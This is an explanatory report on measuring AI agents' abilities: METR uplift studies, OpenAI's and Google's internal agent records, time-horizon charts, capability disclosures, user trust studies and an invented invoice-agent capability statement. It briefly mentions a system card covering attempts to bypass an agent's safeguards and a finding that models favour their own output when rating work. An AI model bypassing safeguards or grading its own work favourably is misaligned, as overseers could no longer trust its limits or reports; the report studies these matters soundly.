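METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As METR (2026) reported in February, the ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others.

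Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI makes no difference to five of a developer's tasks but cuts another five from 20 hours each to 2. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show that AI has no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

Even measuring time had become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR proposed alternatives, including giving everyone the same task.

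### Eight hours on one script

METR tried that design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time, which presumably excludes time when the agent was working and the person was doing something else.

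Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design avoids several problems of the earlier experiment. Nobody had to work without AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to stay away, and participants couldn't hold back tasks. But because there was no group without AI, the result shows only how much more one model helps than the other, not how much either helps compared with working alone.

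A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't mean that the scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. Progress on such a task often slows down after the obvious improvements. Suppose a participant with Opus 4.6 cuts the running time from 60 minutes to 21 in four hours, and only to 20 in the next four. Someone with a slightly better model might get to 20 minutes in four hours, which is half the time, but with a script only one minute faster than the first participant's was by then. The difference between the finished scripts could be small or large, so a buyer would need to know it as well as the speed-up.

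People who work faster don't necessarily produce proportionally more value. In its survey on AI use, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but may not matter much to the project. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value for this reason. Participants in the pilot couldn't switch to less important work, so this problem doesn't distort the comparison between the two models. But it does make it risky to conclude that a research team with Fable 5 would produce 1.8 times as much value.

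METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports. Progress on the task is also easy to measure, since anyone can time a script. Epoch's results suggest that the gap between the same two models could be quite different on a task such as designing an experiment.

### The people or the system?

Critics can object that an uplift study measures the participants as much as the AI. A programmer who knows when to distrust an agent may save hours with it, while a colleague who doesn't may lose hours fixing its mistakes. The same system could therefore get a very different score with other participants.

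This is a serious problem for studies that produce a single number. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates what results repeats of METR's first experiment might produce if they varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. Those results range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, so METR's result was evidence of a slowdown, but far from conclusive.

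Random assignment deals with part of the objection. Skilled people are equally likely to end up with either model, so on average their skill doesn't favour one over the other. In a small study, it may still do so by chance. Suppose four of eight participants are much better than the rest, and a tester randomly splits the eight into two groups of four. In 34 of the 70 possible splits, at least three of the best four land in the same group.

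Giving everyone the same task removes another source of variation, because no group can end up with easier work. But a person can't do the task twice, once with each model, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. Testers can instead use many tasks and have each person do some with each model. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes about 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average, and stresses the need to swap engineers around. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, or up to ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Using two or three engineers for each task would add to the cost.

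The result still depends on who takes part. Random assignment can show that Fable 5 helped METR's participants more than Opus 4.6 did, but people with less experience might gain more from the newer model, or might not notice its mistakes. In Voudouris and colleagues' account of capabilities, the user is part of the context, like the number of invoices, so a tester who wants a general result has to vary the users as well as the tasks.

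The bookkeeper has an easier problem, because only one user matters. For each of the next 20 batches of invoices, they could first decide whether to include it in the trial, then toss a coin to decide whether to use the agent. They would need to record their own working hours, including time spent checking, and any errors that turn up later. The result would show whether the agent saves this bookkeeper time, but not how it would suit another firm.

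## Records of agents in everyday use

The bookkeeper's coin-toss trial would cover one firm and 20 batches of invoices. Companies that build agents have records of far more work that people really wanted done. A success rate from these records depends on which jobs people chose to give the agent, so it may not apply to anyone else.

### One agent, two success rates

Software reliability engineers deal with this problem by using an operational profile, which lists the ways people use a program and the share of use that each accounts for. John Musa set out the method at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s. Testers estimate the probability of success for each kind of use and weight it by its share:

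P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of one kind of use, p is the probability of success on it, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of routine bookkeeping tasks and 50% of unusual ones, and two firms buy it:

| | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 85% | 15% | 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84% |
| Second firm | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58% |

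The agent is the same in both firms. As with large and small batches of invoices, a vendor should publish the two rates separately so that each firm can calculate its own figure. The firm needs only a rough estimate of its mix of tasks. If the second firm is wrong about its share of routine tasks by ten percentage points, its expected success rate changes by only four points.

An operational profile is easier to write than a complete list of functions, because the bookkeeper can sort last year's jobs into a few broad kinds and count them. The jobs within each kind have to be fairly similar, because if "unusual" covers both a foreign currency and a suspected fraud, the 50% may not be accurate for either. Like a count of functions, the average doesn't reflect how important each task is, so a rare task such as changing a supplier's bank details needs its own tests.

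### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, gives detailed records of how the company's research staff use coding agents. It sorts the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The result is close to an operational profile, except that the weights are amounts of text rather than numbers of tasks. In January, most of the text was for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total.

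OpenAI used another agent to classify whether tasks succeeded. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It used an updated method and counted success without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

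Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a person stepped in.

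At these two rates, a team that delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see about 68% of them succeed without help, and a team with the opposite mixture would see 36%. If monitoring grew over time from 20% to 45% of one team's delegated tasks, its success rate would rise from 36% to 49% with no improvement in the agent. OpenAI's grouping by length removes some of this effect, but only if the mixture of work within each group stays about the same. The company warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

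Other figures in the two posts measure activity. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at OpenAI's list prices, and by October $2,400. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes such increases partly to more expensive models and to changes in the models' behaviour and harnesses. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That average counts time in which an agent makes no progress the same as time spent on useful work.

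Researchers value the agents, though. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical choice, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

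Naam also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, and calls it 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios use the same internal figures, the matching benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

For Google, Naam relies on the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October. A companion safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reaches a similarly cautious conclusion about the company's own research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but says some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved.

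OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check on the 12 minutes. METR's formula for the time horizon needs success rates at two or more task lengths. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two groups gives these results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
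| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the internal horizon seems to be a matter of minutes. But the October figure is fragile because it comes from extending a curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse, and the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

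This matters for another of Naam's claims, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which fits the claim. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months, the recent pace reported for METR's tests, would have grown 3.8-fold in the same time. So at 50% success, progress in everyday work looks somewhat slower than on benchmarks, but the gap is much smaller than at 80%.

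### Is the comparison fair?

The longer horizons in Naam's comparison are estimates of what METR would measure, based on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure for this. There is some reason to worry, since the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR called its measurements unreliable.

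Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect the 133-fold and 177-fold ratios, which compare the best models available anywhere with the internal records of two companies. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are better to quote because they compare each company's models with themselves, so the lead doesn't affect them.

METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. Some of those requests are probably impossible because a file is missing or the idea behind them is wrong, which is the third objection Naam answers. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks would fail whatever the agent's ability. The agent's success rate on the remaining tasks would then be 46/85, or 54%, in the two-to-four-hour group, and 41% in the four-to-eight-hour group. The implied 80% horizon would be just over half an hour, twice as long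 as before. The effect is this large because an 80% standard allows only 20% of tasks to fail, and the impossible tasks would account for most of that.

Success also means different things in METR's tests and at work. In the tests, nobody is there to help, so a run ends in success or failure. At work, a researcher may interrupt because the agent is stuck, or because they have changed their mind or noticed a quicker way. If an interrupted task doesn't count as a success without intervention, the record will understate what the agent could have done alone. The classifier can also make mistakes in either direction.

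The estimates of human time may not match either. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's are for "a human", which may mean someone who already knows the company's code. If a newcomer needed four times as long, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take about an hour on METR's scale.

Ratios between short horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If OpenAI's internal work follows the same pattern, a slightly better agent could have a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 12, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 13-fold.

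Some differences have the opposite effect. Researchers presumably avoid delegating tasks they expect agents to fail, so the agents' success rate would be lower across all of the researchers' work. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may also remove many of the hardest ones, because work that depends on judgement is difficult to check. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, lengthens the benchmark horizons and would widen the gap.

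Allowing for both the hopeless tasks and the newcomers would bring OpenAI's 80% horizon to a little over two hours, about a third of the benchmark figure. Both allowances are guesses, so this shows only how easily the ratio can change. Removing the gap altogether would take several generous assumptions, and Epoch's and METR's trials of real work also suggest that the gap exists. Naam is probably right that agents manage much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks, but "33 times" is far too precise.

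The 33-fold gap is consistent with METR's account of its measure. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and this gap is about one and a half. Naam also credits METR with recognising the problem, and cites the harder tests by Kinniment and colleagues as an attempt to address it. The argument is therefore strongest against people who read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what agents will do in an office.

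### People delegate what they expect to work

Everyday records have a problem that fixed tests don't. People choose which jobs to give an agent, and they change their choices as the agent improves. Suppose a firm has 60 routine jobs and 40 unusual ones each month. In January its agent succeeds on 90% of routine jobs and 50% of unusual ones, so the bookkeeper delegates only the routine ones. By June a new version succeeds on 95% and 80%, and the bookkeeper adds 30 of the unusual jobs:

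| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs delegated | 60 | 90 |
| Jobs completed correctly | 54 | 57 + 24 = 81 |
| Success rate in the records | 90% | 90% |
| Expected success if the agent did all 100 jobs | 74% | 89% |

The agent has improved at both kinds of job and does 50% more work, but its recorded success rate is the same. The recorded rate can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. If the bookkeeper had delegated everything at first and then learned to keep the unusual jobs, the rate would have risen from 74% to 90%.

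Both effects may be present in OpenAI's figures. The September post reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hold the success rate down. The researchers were also learning what agents do well, which would push it up. The Rundown AI points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could each explain the rise from 23% to 46%. Stronger models probably account for much of it, though the records can't show how much. Doubling in seven months is a large change for better choices alone to produce, and benchmark scores improved quickly over the same period.

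One remedy is to report what share of their work people delegate, as well as how often the agent succeeds. Anthropic has published such a measure for its own AI research and development. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. This kind of measure can rise even when the success rate is flat. In the bookkeeper's example, the share of jobs the agent completes rises from 54% to 81% with no change in the success rate.

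Anthropic's index weights each task by the time a person would need for it. If Claude led nine 20-minute tasks and a person led one nine-hour task, Claude would have led 90% of the tasks but only 25% of the work. The weighting keeps many small tasks from dominating the result, but makes it depend on rough estimates of human time. Claude also provides some of the ratings. Since Hong found that models tend to prefer their own output, having people rate a sample would make the 26% more convincing.

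The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% either. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and allows for supervision, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks of a certain length without intervention. A company whose staff delegated only a few tasks that agents almost never fail would have a high success rate but a small share of work led by agents.

To find out whether the agent itself has improved, a company has to hold the jobs constant, for example by retesting each new version on a saved sample. It could also pick jobs at random from everything its staff do, including jobs nobody would have thought of delegating, and have the agent try those. This takes more work than reading logs, because somebody has to check the results and redo the failed jobs.

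The bookkeeper can do the same on a small scale by recording the type and duration of every job, including those they don't give to the agent. The complete list gives the firm's operational profile, and each month the bookkeeper can use a few of the jobs they kept to test whether the agent is ready for them.

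## How capabilities are described, and what readers take from the description

A bookkeeper who keeps such records will learn a lot about one agent. But most buyers have only someone else's description, and must judge from it how well the agent would do on their own jobs. The description may leave out conditions that affect success, or give accurate figures that readers misunderstand.

### Cards, levels and skill lists

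Developers usually publish a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A system card describes a whole product and usually includes more about its risks. Much of the information on ability consists of labelled benchmark scores. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, for example, it reported a score of 90% for a capability labelled "general", compared with 86.4% for ChatGPT. Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), points out that this figure came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A buyer could predict from the score that Gemini Ultra would do well on similar exams, but could tell almost nothing about how well it would process invoices, because the test involved no files, tools or long jobs.

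A system card for an agent comes closer to what a buyer needs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system card for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which covers hallucinations, attempts to bypass the agent's safeguards, and dangerous abilities such as hacking. The index also records that the agent needs the user's approval for "sensitive operations like checkout". A buyer can therefore expect the agent to stop before paying a supplier, but can't predict whether it will have matched the payment to the right invoice.

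The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including language, problem solving and social interaction. Its description of level 3 for problem solving begins, "AI systems at this level can handle problems described in everyday language". The OECD places language models at level 3 only for understanding such problems, and nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can handle. A buyer who saw only a rating of 3 could infer that an agent would understand a plainly worded request, but would not learn about this weakness.

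Two systems can also share a level for different reasons. The OECD puts both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT has better social memory and only AIBO has a body. Such levels can help a government follow broad trends if someone keeps the ratings up to date, but ChatGPT 4o is now several generations old.

The European Union needs to describe what AI models can do for a legal purpose, because its AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to decide which models qualify. The framework would use ADeLe to measure a model in four domains, including "Quantitative and Logical Reasoning", and combine the scores into a single measure of generality.

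Whether a model counts as general-purpose can depend on how regulators combine its domain scores. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the threshold is 3. The ordinary average is 3.25, so the model qualifies. The geometric mean is 2.8 and the harmonic mean is 2.3, so it would not qualify under either of those. Burden and colleagues leave regulators to set the threshold and to decide how far to account for tools and other parts of the surrounding system. A buyer can tell from the label "general-purpose" that a model is not a narrow program such as an image classifier, but not how it differs from other general agents. The separate domain scores would be more useful for that comparison.

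Agents can also publish descriptions for other agents to read. The Agent2Agent protocol is a standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file with its name, web address, login requirements, accepted formats and a list of skills. The protocol's specification includes a sample card for a route-planning agent. The entry for one skill, "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer", includes a short description and example requests, such as one for a route to an airport that avoids tolls.

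A buyer could predict that this agent will accept such a request and in what format it will reply. The standard fields don't include a success rate, so the buyer could not predict how often the route will be a good one. An agent card is thus a feature list again, in which each skill is present or absent. It works well for connecting agents, which is its purpose. (The card also has a field named "capabilities", but this covers technical matters such as whether the agent can send a reply in pieces.)

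### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined how much developers had published about 30 general-purpose agents by the end of 2025. They chose agents that were widely used or came from important developers, and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. Eight of these concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%).

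Enterprise agents had the largest gaps, with information missing from 66% of these entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and two agents had information in only one.

Only nine of the 30 agents had capability benchmark results, and only four had a system card for the agent rather than for the model inside it. For most of the others, a buyer would have to guess how the model's results apply to a product with different tools and instructions.

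A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A developer may also have shown results privately to large customers, but that does little to help a small firm.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers generally gave ample information about capabilities but little about safety. The later figure of nine in 30 doesn't establish a decline, because the two editions chose agents by different rules. The first also included a number of agents from academic groups, which tend to publish their results.

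Sometimes no single party can write the full description of an agent's capabilities. For example, HubSpot's Breeze lets a business build its own agent by filling in templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model, so each would have to supply part of the description. Only the business could test the finished agent on its own work.

### How people judge what else a system can do

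People also learn about a system by trying it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to moral philosophy.

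Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. The best program predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81. They then used its predictions in place of human judgements to compare eight language models. The score for each question was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is a person's estimated belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers rescaled the average so that perfect judgement scores 1. A weight of α = 1 suits someone who would use a model if they thought it more likely than not to be right. A weight of 99 suits someone who would want to be 99% sure. These are the results for three of the models:

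| Model | Use if at least 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about stronger models, which does the most harm when mistakes are serious.

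The evidence for that ranking is weak. At a weight of 99%, the gap between GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program's estimate of what people would believe. The score at that weight depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. For all three models, the figures imply an average belief of a little over 60% that those answers would be right. It is safer to conclude that people had trouble anticipating errors from any of the models.

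The paper's theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user might correctly give the first model only arithmetic, and get 100 right answers to 100 problems. After seeing the second model solve advanced calculus problems, the same user might give it 100 problems each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus, and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its success rate in use is 67% instead of 100%. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 mistakes do.

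People's impressions of an AI also carry over from one kind of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance, so they controlled how often it was right at each task. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates about half as much as probability theory implies they should.

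Biswas and colleagues regard it as a mistake to carry beliefs about an agent's ability from one task to another, because a rational user would assess the agent afresh for each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one kind of work is often good at others. But a bookkeeper whose agent writes excellent emails may overestimate how well it reconciles accounts and be slow to correct that impression.

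In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. In an exploratory analysis, whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly for people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. A newcomer who sees an agent fail at something simple may therefore give up on it too soon.

### Information that improves people's predictions

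Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested what a description should include. They recruited 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, job and education. An AI helper was right in 80% of cases. Different groups saw different information about it:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI helper | 78.0% |
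| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer, and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| The answer, and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Anyone who copied every answer would have scored 80%, so overall accuracy was not very informative. The last two groups did slightly better than the AI alone or the unaided participants. The differences were one or two decisions out of 40. The unaided participants also took part separately, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

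Confidence can also mislead people. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was overconfident in half of its mistakes. Compared with people who saw only the answers, the last two groups rejected more of the mistakes that came with a warning but accepted more of the overconfident ones.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 101 people 16 household robot tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. They varied whether participants saw an estimated success rate for the task, a likely way the robot would fail, or either of these for a similar task. Participants valued all four kinds of information, but only the success rate for the task itself improved their predictions, and those who saw it were still right only 61.9% of the time.

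That is a poor result. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, which may partly explain the result. The "estimates" were also the robots' real test results, and a robot that had to estimate its own chances would probably be less accurate.

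The two studies seem to disagree about whether results on similar work help, but the similar cases in Behzad and colleagues' experiment were other examples of the same task, while those in the robot study were different tasks that needed similar skills. So an invoice agent's results on invoices of the same size and currency may be useful, but its results on expense claims may not be.

Users can also learn where a system tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, among answers that fit the pattern. With a minimum ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, GPT-4o had one such pattern on a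 set of school mathematics problems, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which covered 37.6%.

In their user study, teaching people such patterns helped them anticipate a model's errors but did not make their final answers more accurate. A person can rightly distrust an answer without being able to find the correct one. This is less of a problem for the bookkeeper, who can do the reconciliation by hand.

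Ability profiles might help too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes comparing an AI system's profile with the demands of a job, weighting each demand by its importance. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that profiles could help people predict success. Neither suggestion shows that buyers predict better when they have a profile. An experiment like Behzad and colleagues' could test this by giving one group a profile.

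### How readers misread the time horizon

METR's time-horizon chart is accurate, but readers have used it to support claims about things it doesn't measure. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists used the chart to claim that machines with general human ability are close, people worried about safety used it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had extended a result about software to tasks in general, though METR's researchers had not. The journalist Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as warning that "people are reading too much into the graph".

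In January 2026, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the original paper's main authors corrected several misreadings:

| What readers took a four-hour horizon to mean | Correction |
|---|---|
| The agent can work alone for four hours | The four hours are a person's working time, and the agent is usually much faster |
| People can hand over any task shorter than four hours | Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
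| An agent with twice the horizon automates twice as much | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |
| A model with a 10% longer horizon is better | The margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction |
| The figure applies to any work | Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes |

GPT-5's curve illustrates the third correction. The model had about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Doubling its horizon without changing the slope would raise that chance to about 39%, well short of double.

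The name "time horizon" probably misleads readers, because it sounds like a limit on how long an agent can run. The headline number also leaves out the success rate. The wording "50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled newcomer four hours" prevents most of the misunderstanding.

METR's update in November 2026 brought a new round of coverage. MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article as saying that the original chart showed the length of tasks the best models "could successfully complete" doubling every four months. That wording omits the 50% success rate. The original long-run trend was also slower: task length doubled every six to seven months, according to METR's January note. Four months is closer to METR's later estimates for recent models. Faisal's headline that month, "AI Can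 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", also omitted the success rate.

The same article reported that METR's staff had found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Readers could easily miss that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had nonetheless reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends for work of this kind to remain hard to establish.

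### Who chooses the tests

Grill argues that capabilities themselves are "contested constructions and situated accomplishments", which is a more basic problem than misreading. Companies choose which tests to run, what to name them and which results to publish, and they use the results to attract customers and investment. In Grill's account, a test therefore helps to create the capability it certifies, because people start to believe in a general ability once a company names a multiple-choice score after it. To illustrate the possible stakes, Grill notes that Google lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a demonstration.

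"Situated" means that a result depends on people as well as the model. Users share tricks for getting better answers, such as offering to tip a chatbot, so part of what looks like the model's ability is the users' ingenuity.

If an agent reports a €400 difference and the bank statement confirms it, that result does not depend on marketing. But someone decided that finding such differences would count as "reconciliation" and that unclear explanations would not count against the agent. A useful description should therefore give the exact task, the rule for success, and the names of those who chose the tasks and paid for the test.

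### Stating where an agent is meant to work

Makers of automated vehicles state a system's limits through its operational design domain. SAE International's standard J3016 uses this term for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as road type, area, weather and time of day. For example, a manufacturer might design a car to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h.

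The system also needs a plan for when it leaves those conditions. At level 3 of the standard's scale, the car prompts a person to take over, while at level 4 it brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 is for systems that can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

The developer of a general-purpose agent makes something like a level 5 claim, often without evidence for it. Nobody can list all the conditions in which such an agent works, or all its functions. But an operational design domain names a limited set of conditions and excludes everything else, so a firm can write one for a single job even if the vendor can't write one for the whole agent.

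For the invoice job, many conditions are easy to state and check, including the number of invoices, the currencies, the file types and whether a bank statement is present. The harness can check these before each run, without relying on the agent's judgement, and pass the job to a person if any isn't met.

Other conditions are much harder to detect. A program can detect that an invoice is in yen, but not that a supplier changed its terms in a phone call or that two documents contradict each other unexpectedly. Automated cars have this problem too, because there can be a mattress on a dry motorway in daylight. Agents may meet such surprises more often, since one odd sentence in an email can change the job. Specifying operating conditions can still limit where an agent is used, but it can't guarantee success within those limits, so buyers also need test results.

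### A sample statement for the invoice agent

The statement below combines these elements. The agent, the test and every figure are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Configuration | LedgerHand 3.2.1 with model M-7 at medium reasoning effort, no added skills and an empty memory |
| Access and limits | Reads invoices, orders, goods receipts and bank statements; can't post or pay; stops at $8 a run |
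| Date and tester | 9–13 November 2026; an outside accountant, paid by the buyer |
| Task | Match one month's supplier invoices and list every difference above €1; a run succeeds only if the list is complete and correct |
| Test set | 60 past months from 12 firms, five runs each; the accountant sorted them by difficulty before any run |
| Agent's own warnings | 90 results marked "please check", of which 42 were wrong; 210 unmarked, of which 12 were wrong |
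| Known failure | Credit notes issued in a later month than the invoice: wrong in 15 of 25 runs |
| Conditions of use | Up to 150 invoices; euros, dollars or pounds; bank statement present; otherwise a person does the job |
| Not tested | Handwritten documents, suspected fraud, files that change during a run, memory built up over months |

| Difficulty | Months tested | Successful runs | Months correct in all five runs |
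|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 invoices, one currency, all documents present | 30 | 144 of 150 (96%) | 27 |
| 31–150 invoices or several currencies, all documents present | 20 | 81 of 100 (81%) | 13 |
| A document missing or contradictory | 10 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 2 |

The statement leaves out the overall success rate of 82% so that a firm will apply the three rates to its own mix of months. A firm with eight easy months, three larger ones and one with a missing document should expect about 10.5 correct reconciliations out of 12 (0.96 × 8 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.42).

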